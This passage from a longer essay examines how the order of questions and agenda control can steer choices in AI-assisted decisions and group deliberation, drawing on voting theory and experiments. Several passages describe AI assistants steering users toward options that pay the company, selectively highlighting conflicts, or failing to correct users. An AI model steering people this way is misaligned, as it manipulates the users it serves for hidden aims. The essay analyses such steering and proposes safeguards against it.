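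A fixed order also makes conversations tedious, because the assistant has to ask questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant. A company could instead publish a rule for choosing the next question, such as "ask about whatever would best divide the remaining options". The assistant could still adapt to the answers, and auditors could check its conversations against the rule. They would also have to check the list of possible questions, since a company can follow a fair rule and still leave out an important question, such as one about noise.

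### Checking whether the order mattered

When an assistant narrows down a list, it can often check for path dependence without repeating any questions. Suppose a person is choosing among three flats that each have a different two of the three qualities they want. Once the assistant has all three answers, it can apply them in all six orders, and each flat will be the last one left in two of them. The assistant should then say that the answers don't favour any of the flats, and ask which quality the person would give up.

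To check whether the order of its questions changed a person's answers, the assistant has to ask again in a different order and point out any reversals. Replaying the answers isn't enough. Unchanged answers are only weak evidence that the order didn't matter, because people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them. Reversals can also be accidental. If people carelessly give the opposite of their real view 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions, two answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time. With five questions, there is a 63% chance of at least one reversal even if the order has no effect.

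Asking twice makes sense mainly for important decisions and for answers that would change the result. A cooling-off period may not be a good substitute. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman made people wait and encouraged them to reflect, the order effects didn't shrink.

### Pointing out conflicting answers

Order can lead the person in List's model to contradictory conclusions only if their initial views conflict, so an assistant that points out the conflict removes an agenda setter's chance to exploit it. In the national service example, the assistant could show all five statements together and ask the person which one to give up.

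A computer can quickly search a million combinations of statements for contradictions, but first it has to work out what the user meant. Someone who wants a "cheap" holiday may still pay extra for a direct flight. An assistant that treats "cheap" as a strict limit will report a conflict that doesn't exist.

Another obstacle may be that current models often fail to correct users. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether models corrected a false statement in a user's message, and the average score was only 40%. A model that doesn't correct a factual error may also fail to tell users that they have contradicted themselves.

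The assistant could also misuse this safeguard to discourage a choice by pointing out only the conflicts that count against it. Even a sincere challenge can have a large effect. In Yang's experiment, far fewer people sent their cancellation letter when the assistant questioned the decision. It would be safer for the assistant to raise a conflict once, show every answer involved, and then do what the user asks.

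### Letting users reopen answers and set the order

An assistant could keep a visible, editable list of the user's answers it is relying on, such as "under £100, near the station, no hostels", so that answers the user has forgotten don't rule out options. The best time to show the list is just before the assistant does something irreversible, since the people in Sharma and colleagues' analysis who regretted their messages had already sent them.

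Users could also choose what to discuss first, which would reduce the assistant's power over the order. But people who know little about a subject may not know which question would help them most, or recognise a good method. In Besedeš and colleagues' experiment, participants gave the lowest ranking to the most effective method of choosing. A sensible compromise is for the assistant to suggest an order, explain it briefly, and let the user change it.

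Users can also ask "What haven't you asked me about?" or give the same request to a second assistant. A second assistant is a good check on bias from one company's commissions, but it may not reveal blind spots that models share. The six models in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment had similar effects on people's opinions, which suggests this possibility.

### Randomising the order

If an assistant always asks about price first when helping people choose a hotel, it may push thousands of them towards the same hotels. Starting with a random question would remove this consistent bias and let researchers measure how much the order of questions matters. But it would do little for any one user, who would still get a single order and might choose worse because of it.

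A platform can also use random questions to steer users. In Banchio and colleagues' model, the platform's best policy is to choose questions at random, with higher odds for more profitable options. Under that policy, the user who values options A, B, C and D at 5, 6, 10 and 1 misses their favourite, C, 57% of the time. If the assistant instead gave every remaining option an equal chance of coming next, this user would miss C a third of the time, because they would accept B if it came first (one chance in four) or directly after A (one chance in twelve).

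To check a company's claim that its assistant orders options at random, an auditor would need to know each option's odds of coming first, and whether those odds rise with what the company earns from it. Even with equal odds, a random order is worse for a user than one that puts the option best suited to their known tastes first. Randomising can also undo a helpful order of questions, for example by putting one about allergies last. It is most useful when several questions have an equally good claim to come first.

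### Disclosure

Disclosure is meant to stop an assistant from steering users with hidden aims, but trial results are discouraging. "Sponsored" labels and a warning had no statistically significant effect on how many people chose sponsored books, and warnings did not stop biased writing suggestions from shifting people's attitudes. Users who know that an assistant is biased can't tell from that alone what they would have chosen without it or which question it left out.

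A true disclosure can also mislead. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a fitness assistant that claims to work for the user's health but is also designed to keep them using the app. A plain "Sponsored" label can mislead in a similar way when the owner of C pays for a question about D, so the label would have to name who paid.

Gabriel and colleagues suggest training assistants to tell users when and how they are trying to influence them. An assistant that has set an agenda could say, "I started with price because these hotels pay us. If I'd started with location, you would probably have seen Hotel B." The user could then look at Hotel B, which a general warning wouldn't help them find. The trials of labels and warnings did not test disclosures like this, which may work better.

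## Safeguards for groups

A group can protect itself in ways that a person alone with an assistant can't. Its members can rank all the options at once, make their own proposals, or split into separate rooms and compare the results. Each method blocks some kinds of agenda control but not others.

### Ranking all the options at once

A facilitator can't exploit the order of votes if the group votes only once. Each member ranks every option, and a rule combines these rankings into one for the group. Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, points out that the order of comparisons doesn't matter when the group's ranking is *transitive*, meaning that if it places B above A and A above C, it also places B above C. B then wins whatever order the group compares the three options in.

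Leaving an option out can still change the result. Suppose five colleagues are choosing a venue with the *Borda count*, which gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for third.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | A | B | C |
| Two members | B | C | A |

B wins with 7 points, ahead of A with 6 and C with 2. C had no chance of winning, but if the facilitator removes it before anyone ranks the venues, A beats B by three votes to two.

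Vannucci's remedy is to change when members rank the options. In what Vannucci calls a *sequential* procedure, the group settles the list first and then ranks only the options on it, so dropping C makes A win. In a *parallel* procedure, members rank every admissible option while proposing what should be on the final list. The group's ranking comes from these full rankings, so dropping C only removes it from the bottom and leaves B above A. Vannucci proved that the parallel procedure works for any rule that produces a transitive group ranking.

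Protecting the sequential procedure is much harder. The natural safeguard is to require that the group's ranking of A and B depend only on how the members rank A and B. The Borda count violates this condition, which the economist Kenneth Arrow called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* and defended mainly as a way to prevent agenda manipulation. He also proved that, with three or more options, a rule must be a dictatorship if it meets this condition, always produces a transitive ranking, and follows the members whenever they all prefer one option to another. Vannucci drops the last requirement and asks only that the rule not be rigged against any option and not give all the influence to one member. The only rule that meets these conditions ranks all the options equal, regardless of the members' preferences.

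The parallel procedure also has drawbacks. Members have to rank options that may never reach the final list, and with 30 options, many people would probably rank the bottom 20 carelessly. The procedure can also end in a stalemate. Vannucci identifies a family of rules that give members no reason to misreport their rankings, provided that each wants the group's ranking to be close to their own. But in the four-option example where the setter led three voters to W, one of these rules ranks all four options equal, even though every voter prefers Z to W. Vannucci suggests treating such a result as an "error message" about a deep conflict. A group that still has to decide could remove any option that everybody likes less than some other one, and draw lots among the rest.

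Vannucci assumes that a separate procedure decides which options are admissible. In the venue example, A would beat either B or C head to head, so a facilitator who wants B gains by getting C onto the long list. The parallel procedure therefore only moves the power over content to an earlier stage.

Software makes it easy to collect and combine participants' full rankings of the options, but an agenda setter could also use those rankings to find an agenda that leads to the setter's preferred outcome. An AI-run process should therefore close the list of options before anyone submits a ranking, and hide the rankings from the facilitator until the count.

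### Letting members make proposals

The setter in Ali and colleagues' models is powerful because nobody else can propose anything. In the four-option example, W could not be the final result if any member were allowed one more proposal after the setter's last. Voter 1 would propose Z, and everyone would accept it. Voter 3 would propose Y, which would pass with the votes of Voters 2 and 3. Whoever makes the last proposal therefore gains some of the power that the setter loses. Choosing that person by lot would at least keep anyone from planning on having the last proposal.

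An open list has drawbacks too. A new option can upset a settled question, as Rutledge's joint ballot did in 1787. Most people may also not propose anything, as happened in the Polis conversations. It helps to announce when the list will close and to show everyone the complete list before they rank it.

Letting members vote on the order doesn't help a group that has a majority cycle and knows it. With options A, B and C, each of the three orders leads to a different winner. Members who can work this out will vote for the order that produces their favourite option, so the majority preferences among the orders will form a cycle as well. A vote on the order makes more sense when members don't know each other's rankings, because they then have to judge an order by whether it is a sensible way to discuss the subject, such as settling what a plan would cost before asking whether to adopt it.

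Participants on the Stanford platform can decide when to move on and also influence what a panel of experts discusses. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes rooms of 5 to 12 people who work through an agenda of three to six items, then draft, edit and rank questions for the panel.

A group can also separate facilitating from proposing. One system could keep time and call on speakers, and the members or a second system could write the proposals. In the charity experiment, the AI facilitators often repeated one member's suggested split, which gave it an advantage over the others. A facilitator that listed every split the members had suggested, in random order, would avoid this.

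Letting AI draft a group's statements, while giving every member the right to place an alternative beside its text, may be better than a strict ban on AI drafting. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators slightly more often than not, so a ban would lose useful drafts.

### Bonus votes for what matters most

When a group votes on several unrelated proposals, majority voting doesn't account for how much each member cares. Suppose a ramp at the entrance would gain Member 1 90 points and lose Members 2 and 3 10 points each. The ramp fails by two votes to one. Under *storable votes*, members can save votes for the proposals they care about most. *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella, 2011) studies a simple version in which each member gets one bonus vote to add to any one proposal. If Member 1 uses it on the ramp and the others save theirs,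 the vote is tied and a coin toss decides.

The bonus vote protects people with strong preferences. In Casella's model, a chair can't gain an advantage by leaving their own favourite proposal until last in the hope that everyone else will have spent their bonus vote. If everyone else uses the bonus vote on the proposal that matters most to them, each of those votes is equally likely to fall on any of the remaining proposals, so nobody gains by spending theirs early or late.

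The chair can gain only by using the order of proposals as a signal. If the others know that the chair's top priority always comes first, they have a reason to use their bonus votes on other proposals, and the chair wins that first vote more often. With three members and three proposals, the chair in theory gains at most about 2% more than the other members this way.

Casella tested this with 112 students at New York University, who voted in groups of three or four. Each round had three proposals, and each member privately learned how many points they would gain from winning each vote. Chairs placed the proposal they cared about most first in 39% of rounds, second in 19% and third in 42%. Even when a chair ordered proposals consistently, the other members didn't seem to notice the signal. The chair's advantage or disadvantage was always smaller than 1%. The bonus vote made a clear difference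 in groups of four, where the theory predicts that it raises the group's share of the possible improvement over random decisions from 80% to 91%. It made almost no difference in groups of three, as predicted.

A chair who controls only the order of unrelated yes-or-no questions probably has little to gain, at least when members don't know each other's preferences. But in Fischbacher and Schudy's experiment, where everyone's payoffs were public, members traded votes and an early place on the agenda was valuable. An AI platform that uses bonus votes should therefore be careful about showing members each other's preferences before they vote.

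The chair in Casella's study also had to announce the full order of proposals at the start and couldn't remove any. Casella suspects the results would hold for more powerful chairs but leaves this to future work. Storable votes don't help when a group has to choose one of several competing options, such as a venue.

### Discussion before the vote

Discussion can reduce the setter's power by making majority cycles less likely. Suppose a group is choosing between coal, gas and wind power. At first, some members may think about cost, others about pollution and others about jobs. If they come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and pollution, they can place the options on a line, with coal at one end, wind at the other and gas in between. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be placed on one line so that every member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite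 in either direction. The middle member's favourite is then a Condorcet winner.

Few large groups meet this condition exactly. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) therefore measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single line. It used data from nine deliberative polls, in which participants ranked the options on 13 issues before and after a weekend of discussion.

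| Issues | Share fitting one line before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Seven that had received little public attention, such as sharing tax revenue between towns | 49% | 63% |
| Three with moderate attention, all on the goals of electricity policy | 31% | 42% |
| Three with a lot of attention, such as the future of the British monarchy | 75% | 74% |

(The starting levels aren't directly comparable, because the share can't fall below 67% with three strictly ranked options but can be as low as 33% with four. The pattern of changes remains after a rough correction for this.)

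The share rose by an average of 10 percentage points across all 13 issues, but it did not rise on the issues that people had already heard a lot about. Agreement on the best option fell slightly on average, so participants came closer to a shared view of what the dispute was about while still disagreeing about the answer. Most of the change came from the participants who knew the most at the end, among whom the share rose by an average of 15 points, compared with 5 among the rest. On the three widely discussed issues, the share fell by 11 points among the less knowledgeable participants.

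These results are good evidence that discussion can bring preferences closer to a single line. They are weaker evidence that it removes cycles, because all 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner (an option that a majority prefers to each alternative) before discussion. On eight of them, the winner was a different option afterwards.

One of the polls, in New Haven, included an experiment that helps isolate the effect of discussion. In *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) had half the participants discuss the local airport first and then sharing tax revenue, while the other half did the reverse. At the halfway point, the share whose rankings of the tax options fitted one line had risen by 21 percentage points among those who had just discussed taxes and by 7 among those who had discussed the airport. Both halves had read the same briefing materials,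 so most of the 21-point gain came from the discussion. The airport discussion had little effect of this kind, probably because local newspapers had already covered the subject heavily.

Discussion can also make a group's preferences inconsistent. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated groups whose members revise their rankings after hearing from each other. When members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create inconsistencies in the group's preferences rather than remove them.

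The method is expensive. The New Haven organisers interviewed 1,032 people to get 133 participants, and paid each participant $200 for a weekend. Hewitt and colleagues report that Stanford's laboratory has run more than 150 deliberative polls, so researchers could repeat List and colleagues' analysis on a much larger scale if enough of those polls collected rankings.

An AI facilitator could make such discussions easier to hold, but it could also choose the line along which members compare the options. If it sums up the energy debate as "cost against pollution", a member who cares mainly about jobs is at a disadvantage before the vote. This is a form of what Riker called heresthetic, and it works even when the group's majority preferences contain no cycles. The members should therefore name the considerations themselves before the facilitator offers a summary. Once they have ranked the options,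 the software can check for a Condorcet winner. If there is one, the group can choose it without deciding the order in which to vote on the options.

### Running rooms in different orders

Organisers can find out whether the order of topics matters by trying different orders with different groups. Large online deliberations already put people in separate rooms, usually with the same agenda. In the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly, for example, all the groups discussed the same nine questions, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026). An organiser could have half the groups discuss the questions in reverse order with almost no extra work.

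Suppose a city invites 160 residents to discuss closing the high street to cars and puts them in 16 rooms of ten. Eight rooms, chosen at random, discuss traffic first and then the effect on shops. The other eight discuss shops first. All the rooms get the same materials and time, and each ends with a yes-or-no vote on the closure. The city announces in advance that it will treat the result as dependent on order if the number of rooms voting yes differs by five or more between the two orders.

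| Traffic first | Shops first | Chance of a gap this large if order has no effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 rooms say yes | 2 of 8 | 4% | Depends on order |
| 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 13% | Not enough evidence |
| 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 62% | Not enough evidence |

A gap of five rooms or more would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. It also means that most rooms say yes under one order and most say no under the other, so the difference is large enough to matter. The majority also changes in the last row, but a difference that small would arise by chance more often than not.

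The test counts rooms, not residents, because people in the same room influence each other, and 16 rooms is a small sample. If one order gave each room a 70% chance of saying yes and the other gave it 30%, the test would miss the effect about three times out of four. The city would need just over 50 rooms for an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing each room's average support, instead of only its verdict, would help. Subtler effects require many more groups. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) needed 391 groups of three, divided among three conditions, for a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. A result of "not enough evidence" from 16 rooms is therefore little reassurance, but a city that ran the same test at every consultation could combine the results.

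If the result depends on order, the city should do more than average the rooms' votes. It could bring the residents back together, show them how each set of rooms voted and what it emphasised, and hold a final vote with both topics fresh in their minds.

The New Haven poll suggests that this could work. Participants rated the options on sharing tax revenue, and Farrar and colleagues combined the ratings into a scale from −1, for full local control, to 1, for voluntary or subsidised sharing. At the halfway point, the group that had discussed taxes had moved 0.31 towards sharing, while the group that had discussed the airport had barely moved. By the end of the weekend, everyone had discussed both topics and then returned to them together. Farrar and colleagues' figures imply total shifts of about 0.40 for the group that began with taxes and 0.31 for the group that began with the airport. The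 gap between the groups had fallen from 0.33 to 0.10, so the order of topics would have had a large effect on a vote at Saturday lunchtime but a much smaller one on Sunday.

Elections offer a precedent for varying the order in which options appear. *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (2026) cites a study by Ho and Imai that used California's "alphabet lottery", which varies the order of candidates on the ballot, to estimate how that order affects the vote.

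Testing two orders isn't enough when there are many topics, because five topics have 120 possible orders. It makes sense to test the orders that people have reason to worry about, such as one that starts with the topic the organiser cares about most. A facilitator that chooses each topic after hearing the discussion has no fixed order to reverse, so the city could instead compare rooms run by that facilitator with rooms that follow a random order.

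### Logs, audits and a published remit

These protections help little if nobody can tell whether the organisers used them. A public log of each statement's chance of appearing would have exposed the 16-month Polis bug within days.

A useful log records who proposed each option, which options the organiser rejected and why, what the facilitator asked, and which version of the software was running. It should also record what each participant saw. Weinberg warns that an AI system may tailor background material to people's education, leaving members of the same discussion to work from different facts.

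An auditor who has the members' rankings can list every option that could have won under some order of the votes, using the fast methods that Bredereck and colleagues found for constructing a winning agenda. If the list contains only the actual winner, no facilitator could have changed the result by reordering the votes, as long as the members voted myopically. The auditor doesn't need the members' names, and publishing them would make it easier for people to put pressure on each other.

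Auditors can check a summary by reading a random sample of the comments and looking for each concern in the summary. In Weinberg's transit example, 200 of the 10,000 comments mention one neighbourhood. A sample of 300 would include about six of these, with about a one in 400 chance of including none, so an auditor would very probably notice that the neighbourhood is missing from the summary. A sample this size would usually miss a concern that only five people raised, so participants also need a way to report omissions.

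Weinberg recommends letting participants correct AI summaries before the officials who will decide see them. vTaiwan, a Taiwanese programme that uses Polis, partly does this by letting participants see opinion groups form as people vote. But Weinberg finds that publicly sponsored consultations still largely fail to show people how the software classified what they wrote. No international standard exists for AI tools in public deliberation, and public bodies often waive their right to audit a supplier's software or exercise it poorly. The need for safeguards is growing as governments take on larger consultations. Engaged California, a state programme that first asked residents about rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires of 2025, receives so many comments that Weinberg thinks only AI can sort them.

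A published *remit* covers the part of the agenda that organisers settle before anyone is invited. It should say what the group may decide, who wrote the opening question, what happens if the group reaches no decision, and what the government will do with the result. Citizens' assemblies provide some models. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes that organisers typically publish summaries of the process, and that in Ireland a parliamentary committee reviews an assembly's recommendations and presents the report to the government. This makes it harder for a government to quietly ignore a recommendation, though an assembly's decisions aren't always binding.

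The remit should also state how much support a recommendation needs. Assemblies often forward only recommendations with more than 75% support. A high threshold makes it harder to lead a group away from the default in small steps, but it also lets a quarter of the members keep a default that the rest want to change. This gives whoever writes the remit considerable power, because they choose the default. For example, if the question is whether to close the high street to cars, the street stays open even when 70% want to close it. If the city has already closed it as a trial and asks whether to reopen it, the same 70% can keep it closed.

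Publishing the remit lets people object to such choices but not change them. An organiser could let residents change them by sending the draft remit to a small group, drawn by lot, before inviting the full assembly. The group would need the right to add questions as well as comment on the wording, because a missing question is harder to notice than a badly worded one.
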